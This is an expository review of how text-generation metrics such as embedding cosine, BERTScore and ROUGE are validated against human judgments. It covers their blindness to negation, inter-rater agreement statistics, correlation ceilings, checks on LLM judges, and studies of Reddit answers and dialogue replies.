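When an encoder (the network that produces the embeddings) averages n token vectors, a change to one of them moves the average by only 1/n of that change. Replacing a word also changes the vectors of the other words, which can add to the effect. Averaging also ignores the order of the vectors. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so their averages differ only because each word's vector depends on its neighbours.

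When a metric represents a whole text by the vector of one token, the choice of token affects which errors it detects. MAUVE, a metric for open-ended text, compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones and represents each text by the vector of its last token. He et al. replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in each passage of about 256 tokens. With GPT-2, MAUVE's default underlying model, the score fell by 99% when the random tokens were at the end of the passages but by only 1% when they were at the beginning. With RoBERTa, it fell by 96% when they were at either end and by just under 90% when they were in the middle.

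Developers usually train sentence encoders by contrastive learning. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and process many pairs at once in a batch. For a text a and its partner b, a common training objective is to minimise

Loss = −log [ e^(cos(a, b)/t) ÷ Σ e^(cos(a, x)/t) ]

The sum runs over b and all the other texts x in the batch, and t is a small constant. The loss is low when a is much closer to its partner than to the other texts.

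Most of those other texts are about something else, so the encoder can keep the loss low by representing the topic. With t = 0.05, a partner with a cosine of 0.8, and 1,000 unrelated texts with cosines of 0.2, the loss is about 0.006, which leaves almost nothing to correct. If the batch also contained a negated version of the partner with a cosine of 0.85, the loss would jump to 1.3 and training would push that version away. But ordinary batches rarely contain a sentence's negation or a copy with one number changed.

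The data that researchers use to check encoders have a similar bias. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) points out that the usual scale for human similarity ratings mainly measures topic. Two sentences get 0.6 out of 1 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. An encoder can therefore agree well with these ratings and still place a statement close to its negation.

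### Negation, obligations and quantities

In an example from Cao, "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" have a human similarity rating of 0.96. But eight of nine encoders gave the first sentence a higher cosine with its own negation than with this paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. For one encoder, the cosine was 0.94 with the negation and 0.82 with the paraphrase.

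Across a larger set of sentence pairs, the outcome depended on how close the paraphrase was. Cao tested whether each sentence scored as more similar to its partner or to its own negation. The negation was closer in 52% of cases when people had rated the pair's similarity between 0.6 and 0.8, while the partner was closer in 77% of cases when they had rated it between 0.8 and 1. Negation therefore does affect the encoders' similarity scores, but moderate rewording can affect them as much.

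The effect also appears in longer texts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their cosine is 0.96, and it rises to 0.98 when one of them is negated. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) used cosine to compare a model's answers with reference answers, and negated one reference as a check. The model's answer was closest to the original reference and second closest to the negated one. These are single examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

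Negation does change a text's vector. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in encoders that match texts with images, adding "not" to a concept moved its text vector in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of the vector's length. For vectors of length 1, the cosine equals 1 − d²/2, where d is the distance between them, so a shift of 0.31 still leaves a cosine of 0.95. Cao also improved the handling of negation without retraining the encoders, by giving more weight to the dimensions that best separated negations from paraphrases. Both results suggest that the vectors contain information about negation but that ordinary cosine gives it little weight.

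Most tests of negation mix differences in meaning with differences in wording, because they compare negations, which usually change a word or two of a sentence, with paraphrases, which usually change most of the words. To separate meaning from wording, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) uses four variants of each original sentence, which either agree with it or contradict it, in either similar or different words. It tests nine encoder set-ups on a total of 80 pairs from two tasks.

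Frias compared contradictions worded like the original sentence with agreements worded differently. Almost every contradiction scored higher than almost every agreement, with an AUC of exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task and never above 0.04. When both kept about the same number of the original words, the two best encoders separated them well, with AUCs from 0.79 to 0.90.

In open-ended evaluation, wording usually interferes with embedding comparisons. LlamaIndex, a software kit for building applications on language models, has an answer-grading tool that by default accepts any answer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When Frias tested this setting, the tool accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

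In a further test with one encoder, Frias found that some changes in meaning were harder to detect than negation. The test compared faithful rewrites of instructions with altered ones, using two sets of texts. The AUC was 0.43 and 0.44 for negated instructions, which is slightly worse than guessing, 0.16 and 0.07 for changes in a quantity or unit, and 0 and 0.125 for changing "must" to "should". In one instruction, changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" left a cosine of 0.96. The exact values are uncertain because the two sets contained only 15 faithful rewrites in total. But the order makes sense, since replacing "must" with "should" or one number with another barely changes the topic or the wording.

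### Does the cosine itself measure similarity?

A more basic objection is that the cosine between learned vectors may be arbitrary. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved this for a type of recommendation model. The model gives each user and each item a vector, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. In one common version of the training, nothing fixes the scale of each dimension. Multiplying a dimension by any nonzero number in all the item vectors, and dividing it by the same number in all the user vectors, leaves every prediction unchanged.

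Rescaling the dimensions of the item vectors changes the cosines between items. Two items with vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first dimension by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Multiplying the second dimension by 3 instead gives a cosine of −0.8. The model fits the data equally well in all three cases, so the data cannot determine whether the items are similar. Steck and colleagues also showed that a different version of the training gives unique cosines, though not necessarily meaningful ones. They expected similar trouble in deep neural networks but did not prove it.

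Bouhsine (2026) replied in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from training with one measure and comparing with another. Contrastive learning commonly keeps every vector at length 1 during training, which prevents the dimensions from being rescaled freely. Steck and colleagues had also suggested training for cosine similarity as a remedy. Their proof is therefore a weak argument against modern sentence encoders. It may be more relevant to BERTScore, whose underlying models were trained to predict missing words, not to produce meaningful cosines.

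Bouhsine goes further and says that the cosines of sentence encoders trained this way reflect genuine relationships in meaning. The results on negation are evidence against a claim this general. After training, the cosine between two texts can be well defined and still depend mostly on topic and wording. Encoders also differ, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes checking each encoder's geometry before relying on its cosines.

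### How much the metrics resemble one another

If embedding metrics captured much that word overlap misses, they should rank systems differently from ROUGE and BLEU, and more like people do. *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* (Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 270,000 scores from nine datasets of dialogue, summaries, translations and image descriptions. The automatic metrics included BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and MoverScore, which also matches contextual embeddings. The human ratings covered qualities such as readability and faithfulness to the content.

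For each text, Colombo and colleagues ranked the systems by each measure and counted the share of system pairs that two measures put in opposite orders. On average, this share was 20% for two automatic metrics, 16% for two human ratings, and 35% for an automatic metric and a human rating. Unrelated rankings would give about 50%. The automatic metrics were thus much closer to one another than to human ratings. The gap was especially large for dialogue and smaller on older summarization datasets, which researchers had often used to develop new metrics.

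Combining the metrics helped little. Colombo and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict human ratings from all the automatic scores, and the correlation between its predictions and the actual ratings rarely exceeded 0.4 on new data. Human ratings of the text's other qualities were much better predictors, and adding the automatic scores to them barely improved the predictions.

Some of this resemblance comes from the choice of metrics, since five of them were variants of ROUGE. The human ratings may also resemble one another partly because a judge who likes a text tends to rate it highly in every respect. The study left out metrics based on GPT-3 and GPT-4, so its results don't cover LLM judges. Within those limits, reporting both ROUGE and BERTScore provides less evidence than reporting two independent metrics would. If both score the same system higher, they may be measuring the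 same similarity in wording.

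## How human evaluation is used to check a metric

Researchers have to compare a metric's scores with human judgments to find out whether the metric is a valid proxy for quality. In *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) reviewed 102 papers that evaluated text generation, drawn from two 2023 conferences. About 57% of the papers used human evaluation, but only a small minority checked whether its results agreed with their automatic metrics.

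### From sampled outputs to a comparison

Suppose researchers want to check BERTScore on advice questions such as "How can I fall asleep faster?" They first draw 50 questions at random, because hand-picked ones could make the metric look better or worse than it is, and collect an answer to each from four systems. They can also add the human-written references to the sample to see how the judges rate the texts that the metric treats as ideal.

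Next, the researchers remove the systems' names and shuffle the answers, so that judges can't favour a system they know or rate one system's answers while fresh and another's while tired. For *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), three graduate students compared descriptions of parts of a neural network in random order, without knowing which method had produced each description.

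The researchers then choose the judges, write instructions and have two or more people judge the same answers independently. They measure how much the judges agree. Finally, they calculate the correlation or pairwise agreement between the metric and the human judgments, both for single answers and for each system's average.

Published evaluations often omit or don't describe some of these steps. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate longer generated texts. Only about half gave any information about the instructions, and 22% described a procedure to ensure the quality of the judgments. Of the papers with more than one judge, 51% reported how well the judges agreed.

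### Ratings, choices and marked errors

A rating question might read: "How useful is this answer to someone who wants to fall asleep faster? Give a whole number from 1 (useless or harmful) to 5 (very useful)." Many researchers ask several such questions about each text. *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) uses nine to rate answers to scientific questions, including whether an answer is concise, connects its ideas logically and represents its sources correctly. With separate questions, researchers can find out that a metric's scores correlate with human ratings of relevance, for example, but not of correctness.

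Ratings are quick to collect, but one judge's 3 may be another's 4. A pairwise choice avoids this problem: "Which answer would help this person more? Choose A, B or 'about equally good'." Celikyilmaz and colleagues note that comparisons have produced higher agreement in some studies. However, comparisons don't show whether the preferred text is any good, and the number needed for each question grows quickly, from six with four systems to 45 with ten. Judges can save work by picking only the best and the worst of four answers, which settles five of the six pairs.

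People often find two answers equally good, but two BERTScores are almost never exactly equal, so researchers need a rule for handling ties. Leaving out pairs that people rated as ties removes the closest decisions and can make the metric look more accurate. Researchers can instead treat two scores as tied when they differ by less than a threshold, which they should choose using data separate from the evaluation.

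Under a third kind of instruction, judges mark errors: "Highlight every passage that contains an error. Label it major if it could mislead the reader and minor if it could not." If the scoring deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error, "Drink coffee after lunch" loses five points for one highlighted word. BERTScore would average that word's score with those of three good matches. Marking errors takes longer than the other methods and requires judges who can recognise them, which means experts for a mathematical proof. It also works poorly for a dull or incomplete answer, where there may be nothing to highlight.

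Yes-or-no judgments were the most common form (26%) in the papers that Mei and colleagues read, followed by pairwise choices and Likert ratings such as the 1-to-5 scale above (22% each). Some papers used more than one form.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges who label answers as acceptable or unacceptable will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

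Suppose judge X accepts 60 of 100 answers, judge Y accepts 50, and they give the same label to 70. If they had labelled at random with the same totals, both would accept 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the answers and both would reject 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

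Kappa becomes unstable when nearly every text gets the same label. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two annotators agreed on the sentiment label for 98% of the texts, yet kappa was near zero. For example, if two judges each label 99 of 100 texts positive but choose different exceptions, they agree on 98 texts. The agreement expected by chance is 98.02 texts, so kappa is about −0.01, even though the judges may have labeled the texts well. Such a sample is also useless for testing a metric, because there are almost no differences in quality to detect.

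Cohen's kappa is for two judges who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also handles larger groups, missing judgments and ordered scales, and for this reason Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, use it to compare annotators across 20 datasets. It starts from disagreement:

Alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

For numerical ratings, one version of alpha measures disagreement by the squared difference, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts far less than one between 1 and 5. Suppose two judges give four answers the ratings 1 and 2, 2 and 2, 4 and 5, and 5 and 5. The average squared difference between the two ratings of the same answer is 0.5. The average across all pairs of the eight ratings, including pairs from different answers, is 5.57. Alpha is 1 − 0.5/5.57, or 0.91, although the judges gave identical ratings to only half the answers.

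Agreement varies widely with the task. In the datasets of Omar and colleagues, alpha was 0.60 for ratings of summaries, 0.31 for persuasiveness and 0.28 for one set of preferences between texts. For several sets of preferences about generated images, video and speech, it was 0.12 or less. A low value may mean that people want different things or that the instructions were unclear, and Mei and colleagues point out that we cannot tell which from the coefficient alone.

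### How disagreement limits a metric's correlation

When judges disagree, even a perfect metric cannot match their ratings exactly. The usual calculation treats each rating as the text's true quality plus a random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true quality, and under this model it equals the correlation between two judges. Fernandez and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.33 between two teachers who rated error explanations, so 33% of the variance in each teacher's ratings would come from quality and the rest from error.

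Averaging the two teachers' ratings halves the error variance, from 0.67 to 0.335, and leaves the 0.33 from quality unchanged. The reliability of the average is therefore 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.335), or about 0.50. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result for any number of judges k whose ratings correlate at r:

Reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a metric's scores equaled true quality, their expected correlation with the average rating would be the square root of that rating's reliability, here √0.50, or about 0.71. This limit is higher than the reliability itself because only the ratings contain error, whereas a correlation between two panels of judges is lowered by error in both sets of ratings.

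| Judges per text (r = 0.33) | Reliability of their average | Highest expected correlation for a metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

If a metric correlates at 0.35 with the two teachers' average, its estimated correlation with true quality is therefore 0.35 ÷ 0.70 = 0.5. The correction makes a mediocre result look somewhat better, but a correlation near zero stays near zero.

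The limit falls further if the automatic scores vary from run to run, as an LLM judge's scores may. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) multiplies the reliability of the human ratings by that of the automatic scores, then takes the square root. If repeated runs correlate at 0.8, the limit of 0.70 becomes 0.63.

Outperforming a single human is a much lower standard than reaching this limit. A study of spoken English, *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), compared individual trained raters with the consensus of 80. One rater's fluency scores had a reliability of 0.37, slightly higher than the teachers' 0.33. The average of 80 raters had a reliability of 0.98, so a perfect system could reach a correlation of 0.99 with it. A typical single rater reached about 0.6, so a system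 at 0.65 would beat that rater and still be far below 0.99.

All these figures depend on modelling each rating as quality plus random error. The model assumes that the judges are equally reliable and rate the same underlying quality, and that their errors are independent of one another, of the text's quality and of the metric's scores. If both teachers prefer long explanations, the formula counts this shared preference as quality, which benefits a metric that favours length. The formula also counts real differences of opinion as error, such as when one teacher cares about mathematical precision and the other about what students really do.

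The simple version also assumes that every text is equally hard to rate. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) instead allows the noise in ratings to differ between items when estimating the limit.

The teachers' correlation is an estimate. If their 180 rated explanations count as independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.45, which puts the limit between 0.57 and 0.79. In a small sample, a metric could also exceed its expected limit by chance. The limit of 0.70 applies only to single texts. When researchers average ratings over many texts from each system, most of the random error cancels, so the limit for comparisons between systems is much higher.

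### Who the judges are and what they reward

A highly reliable panel gives consistent ratings, but it may consistently rate the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared an LLM judge with two human panels that had rated the same items. The panels' average ratings had reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, so the judge could have reached a correlation of about 0.9 with either. It agreed strongly with one panel and showed no correlation with the other. The study covers one dataset and does not identify the cause, though it suggests differences in how the ratings were commissioned. A reported correlation with human judgment is therefore incomplete unless the report identifies the raters.

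Users know best whether an answer helped them, but they may not notice that part of it is false. Crowd workers, whom researchers hire through online platforms, can judge many texts quickly, but Celikyilmaz and colleagues warn that the quality of their work is hard to control. Experts can catch errors that others miss, but they are expensive and may value precision that ordinary users don't need. Of the papers in Mei and colleagues' review that described their judges, 50% used domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the papers' own authors. Authors may recognise their own system's style, so removing its name might not keep them impartial.

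A judge who lacks the time or knowledge to check the facts can still see that an answer is long and well written. If length raises both the human rating and the metric's score, the two will agree for the wrong reason. For example, if each has a correlation of 0.6 with length and they have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.36. Researchers can check for this by comparing answers of similar length or calculating the correlation with length held constant. Asking judges to rate correctness and fluency separately also helps, as long as they can assess correctness.

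### How many texts and systems

The papers in Mei and colleagues' review that reported these numbers used a median of 170 texts and three judges. The number of texts ranged from 10 to 23,040. None of the papers used a power analysis, which calculates beforehand how many texts a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

With 170 independent texts, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.21 to 0.48. That is enough to show that the metric correlates with human judgments, but often not enough to show that it is better than another metric. The true interval is usually wider because answers to the same question or from the same system resemble one another. Oliva and colleagues cite summarization research that accounted for such uncertainty and found wide intervals for the correlations between metrics and human judgments.

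Comparisons between systems have only one data point per system, however many texts are averaged. A correlation of 0.9 across five systems has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99. With only three systems, a metric that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six. Collecting more judgments per text doesn't solve this problem. Researchers need more systems, preferably including some of similar quality, because they usually want the metric to tell such systems apart.

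### Repeating human evaluations

Attempts to repeat published human evaluations have mostly failed. Belz, Thomson and colleagues tried to organise a large set of repeat studies, but only 13% of the papers they examined were practical to repeat and had enough information available, either published or on request. They first reported that all but one of the experiments they selected had flaws that made an exact repetition of doubtful value. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) describes the problems and reports that, by then, they had found flaws in every selected experiment. Some were programming mistakes, such as showing judges the wrong system's texts. This could make a good metric look bad, because its scores and the ratings would belong to different texts.

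*ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) carefully repeated a human comparison of how fluent generated texts were and could not reproduce the original result. The new participants called the two texts equal less often. A metric's measured accuracy could change between two such studies because people used the tie option differently, even if the texts and the metric's scores stayed the same.

### Where LLM judges fit

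Researchers can give an LLM judge instructions similar to those they give a person. The judge doesn't need a reference, so it can score "Keep your bedroom cool and dark" highly without comparing it to advice about coffee, and it can give an answer a low score because of one wrong word. LLM judges therefore don't necessarily fail where similarity metrics do. But their scores are still substitutes for human judgments and need the same kind of check. People first label a sample, and if the LLM's labels match theirs well enough, researchers can use it to label the thousands of texts that people have no time to read.

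Recent studies often find that an LLM judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators marked whether language models' responses broke particular rules. The LLM judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two graduate students rated how strongly 100 open-ended responses endorsed limits on human rights, from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1 gave the same rating as one student 80% of the time and as the other 62% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 56% of the time.

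Both tasks involved identifying what a response contained or which position it took, which is easier than judging how good it is. *Steering Without Breaking* compared its LLM judge with people on several properties and found 99% agreement on sentiment and 97% on topic, but only 73% on fluency. Even these figures may be too high, because the annotators saw the judge's label and marked whether they agreed with it.

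An LLM judge can also make different mistakes from humans even when the kappas are similar. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used four categories to classify what happened to a model's claim after a user disputed it. Kappa was 0.52 between the LLM judge and a human and 0.54 between two humans. But when both humans chose the same category for a response, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. The match rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four categories into two, claim kept and claim dropped, so the judge was usable only for that broader distinction.

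*AltRA-Test* is a stricter check. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the LLM's label and recalculates alpha. By default, the LLM passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) grows by less than 10%, even after allowing for sampling error. If human alpha is 0.60, for example, the recalculated alpha must stay above 0.56. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, but no model passed on persuasiveness with the standard prompt.

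About 100 items were often enough for a decision. But the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is 0.2 or above.

LLM judges have their own biases. Oliva and colleagues say that these judges tend to favour long or polished answers over accurate ones, and that their scores change with the wording of the prompt. D'Souza and colleagues found that four openly available models were too lenient and easy to mislead when answers contained deliberate faults, such as a sentence about an Olympic basketball final in an answer about nitrogen in the Pacific Ocean. Different judges also don't always agree with each other. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), a Qwen model matched human labels 80.9% of the time but matched GPT-5.4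 only 73.4%.

Researchers sometimes check a metric against an LLM judge instead of people. Even if the judge agrees well with people, a metric that agrees with the judge may not. If a metric correlates at 0.7 with the judge and the judge correlates at 0.7 with people, the metric's correlation with people could be anything from −0.02 to 1. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the metric directly with the human labels used to check the judge.

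## What experiments on open-ended answers, dialogue and stories found

Krishnappa and colleagues built the RECOM dataset to find out what similarity scores measure when a question has no single right answer. They collected 132,728 r/AskReddit posts from September 2025, kept the 25,000 with the most comments and replies, and picked 15,000 of those at random. They then told five openly available models with 7 to 10 billion parameters to answer each question in fewer than 50 words. The Reddit replies are newer than all five models, so no model could have seen them in training. The researchers dropped every question on which any model refused to answer or described itself as an AI, which left 11,528 questions.

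One of the questions was "What is the least stressful job?" A model suggested park ranger, but many other answers would have been just as good. Krishnappa's team therefore used every direct reply in a thread as a reference. They took the answer's score against its best-matching reply for ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore, but averaged over all the replies for whole-text cosine and MoverScore. This choice greatly affects the scores. One model's answers averaged a ROUGE-1 F1 of 23% against the best-matching reply but only 8% across all replies.

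The random baseline compared each thread's replies with an answer the same model had given to a different question. For example, the suggestion to become a park ranger might be compared with replies about the best flavour of Pop-Tart. Shuffling the answers this way keeps their length and style the same and removes only the match in content.

The table gives average scores in percent. Its last two columns give the largest Cohen's d between any two models, before and after correcting for answer length.

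| Metric | Five models | Shuffled pairs | Largest d between models | Largest d, length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 | 0.40 | not reported |
| BERTScore precision | 84.8 to 86.7 | 83.5 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| BERTScore F1 | 85.3 to 86.6 | 84.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| MoverScore | −2.1 to −0.8 | −6.7 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Whole-text cosine | 28.6 to 29.2 | 4.7 | below 0.1 | not reported |

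A raw BERTScore F1 of 86.6% is only 2.3 points above the average for shuffled pairs, although it looks like near-perfect agreement with the community. Rescaling, which sets the score of unrelated web sentences to zero, puts the five models between 19.8% and 26.6%. Shuffled pairs still score 13.8% on that scale, partly because even an answer to the wrong question is scored on its best match among many replies.

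Whole-text cosine separates real pairs from shuffled ones much better than BERTScore precision does (about d = 2, compared with about 0.8). But the five models' average cosine scores are within 0.6 points of one another. A second encoder gave the same pattern, with all five models between 25.0% and 25.3% and shuffled pairs at 5.5%.

Krishnappa and colleagues suggest that contrastive training explains both results, because it teaches encoders to group texts by topic. Five different answers about stressful jobs therefore end up about equally close to the replies. This is plausible, but they did not test it on an encoder trained another way. Cosine similarity still separated the models poorly when they used only the best-matching reply, so averaging over replies is not the whole explanation.

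### Answer length and apparent differences between models

BERTScore precision, which seemed to succeed where cosine failed, ranked the models from shortest to longest answers. Qwen came first, averaging 11.9 words, followed by Falcon (15.1), Mistral (27.3), Granite (32.4) and Llama (32.8). For high precision, a 33-word answer needs good matches for many more words than the 19 in an average reply.

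To remove the effect of length, Krishnappa and colleagues fitted one straight line to all 57,640 answers, predicting score from word count. They subtracted each predicted score from the actual score and recalculated d from the differences. The largest difference in BERTScore precision fell from 0.63 to 0.09. MoverScore's largest difference hardly changed, so MoverScore responds to something besides length, though not necessarily to anything readers would value.

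Correcting for length can also remove a real difference in quality if short answers suit r/AskReddit better. The fall to 0.09 shows that word counts account for nearly all of the apparent difference between the models, but it doesn't show which models gave better answers.

RECOM has no human ratings that could settle this, so three LLM judges from different developers scored the answers to 1,000 of the questions. Their relevance scores clearly separated answers to the wrong question, which got about 1.2 out of 5, from real answers, which got 4.1 to 4.6. But their scores for how well the answers reflected the community's views hardly differed between the five models, with a largest d of 0.10 to 0.16. Relevance scores differed more, with a largest d of 0.40 to 0.57, and models with longer answers tended to score higher. BERTScore precision ranked the models in roughly the opposite order, with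 shorter answers tending to score higher.

The five models are similar in size and may be similar in quality, in which case their nearly equal cosine scores are correct. RECOM shows that cosine responds strongly to topic and that BERTScore precision responds to length, but it cannot show that either metric misranks good and bad answers, which would require human judgments of the same texts.

### Likeness to a reply and the quality of a reply

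Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, collected such judgments for a dataset called UPHELD. Professional writers hired through Upwork wrote conversations about everyday matters such as choosing a phone, following a recipe or cancelling a subscription. At each point in a conversation, language models received the conversation so far and wrote the next turn. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5.

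Five people then compared each model's turn with the writer's, without knowing where either came from. They rated how similar the two were in content and in style. They also judged whether the model's turn continued the conversation reasonably, and could call it unreasonable if it was rude, rambling or unhelpful.

Only the question about reasonableness concerns quality, since the content and style ratings measure similarity to the reference. In one conversation, a user asks how to check whether a printer is the default. The writer's reply names the right menus for Windows and Mac, while the model's reply names similar menus and also explains what to look for and click. One rater gave the model's reply 3 out of 5 for content and the lowest score for style, but called it reasonable. The instructions required the low content score, because they allowed at most 3 for a reply that contained everything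 in the reference plus further relevant detail.

Subasic and colleagues tested 12 metrics against these ratings. The table shows the range of correlations within each family of metrics.

| Metric family | Same content | Same style | Reasonable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text cosine | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (precision, recall, F1) | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.07 to 0.17 |
| ROUGE (four versions) | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.12 |
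| LLM judges (four prompts) | 0.23 to 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.00 to 0.13 |

Cosine similarity was the best measure of shared content, but its scores were almost unrelated to whether a reply was reasonable. Reporting only the 0.58 as "correlation with human judgment" would be accurate, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence about quality.

Raters found most replies reasonable, and such lopsided labels limit how high the correlations with reasonableness can go. But that limit alone doesn't explain a correlation as low as 0.01. If one reply in ten were unreasonable, a normally distributed score that separated the two groups perfectly would still have a correlation of nearly 0.6 with the label. Disagreement among the raters also lowers the correlations. Their average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items.

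ROUGE-L correlated with the content rating at 0.68 on items where all five raters agreed, compared with 0.33 across all items. Some of this increase must come from removing noise, but unanimous items are also easier. Raters agreed most on two kinds of test reply that the researchers had added as checks, random turns and paraphrases of the writer's own turn, and any similarity metric can tell those apart.

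The low figures for LLM judges are weak evidence of how well such judges assess quality, because most of the prompts were about whether the two replies conveyed the same information. When the prompt used the raters' own instructions, the correlation with reasonableness was still only 0.08, but the lopsided labels affect this result too.

Subasic and colleagues tested a version of Llama that they had trained further on other conversations by the same writers. Its scores for content and style, which measured similarity to the writers' turns, were about 40% higher than those of the older models, including the Llama model it came from. People rated its replies about as reasonable as the other models' replies. A developer who chose between the two Llama models by similarity would see a large improvement that did not appear in the ratings of reasonableness.

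These conversations are also less open than Reddit questions. The researchers had GPT-4o write two continuations for each of 100 turns and judge whether their content was similar. It judged them similar for 93% of the turns, compared with 74% of 100 open-ended questions. Two answers from one model are probably more alike than answers from two people, so both figures may be too high, but the gap suggests that the tasks narrowed what a speaker could sensibly say. Cosine similarity failed to track reasonableness even in these relatively favourable conditions.

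Similarity scores correlated more strongly with reasonableness in one of the two other datasets tested. This dataset contained conversations from LLM Arena, where users compare chatbots, and the reference was the answer that most users had preferred. The correlation was 0.28 for cosine similarity and 0.31 for ROUGE-1. In the other dataset, Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations between people, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.06.

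A random forest, which averages many decision trees, combined the other metrics' scores to predict reasonableness in UPHELD with a correlation of 0.52. The same model reached only 0.18 on LLM Arena and 0.04 on Topical-Chat, apparently because it had learned patterns in UPHELD that did not hold in the other two datasets.

### Replies on Twitter and in a technical help forum

In 2016, *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues) gave researchers reason to distrust similarity scores for conversation. In its example, one speaker suggests seeing a film. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active," and the model's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both are natural, but they share no words and mean opposite things. BLEU gives the model's reply 0, and even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would give it a low score.

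The researchers took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical discussions about the Ubuntu operating system. Each had five possible replies: one picked at random from elsewhere, three chosen or written by different computer models, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded two volunteers for low agreement with the rest, then split the others into two random halves. The rank correlation between the halves' ratings was about 0.95.

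The metrics were far below this. On Twitter, the Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 0.10 for ROUGE-L and between 0.18 and 0.20 for three embedding metrics. BLEU-2, which counts single words and word pairs, had the highest correlation, at 0.39. On the Ubuntu discussions, no metric had a statistically significant correlation, and the correlation for the cosine between averaged word vectors was −0.16. With only 100 replies per collection, a true correlation of 0.2 could easily go undetected, so the Ubuntu result rules out only strong agreement.

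Even BLEU-2's correlation of 0.39 with human judgements is doubtful. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words, it fell to 0.13, although the correlation for single words rose from 0.13 to 0.21. If BLEU-2 had been measuring how good the content was, removing words like "the" should not have eliminated most of its correlation.

Almost none of the replies had a four-word run that matched the reference, so BLEU-4, which earlier work on dialogue had used, scored only four of them above one billionth. The other scores differed only because the software used smoothing, a small adjustment that prevents scores of exactly zero when there is no such match.

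Two further examples show how the embedding metrics went wrong. In one, the reference is a thank-you for information about the size of a stadium, and the candidate is "makes sense. thanks!" People rated the candidate highly, but the metrics did not. In the other, someone has just said they feel sadder than ever. The reference is an offer to listen, and the candidate is "i 'm just so happy for you". The metrics scored this candidate highly, probably because "happy" and "welcome" have similar vectors and both texts contain "i". It is a terrible reply to what the person said, but none of these metrics uses the preceding conversation.

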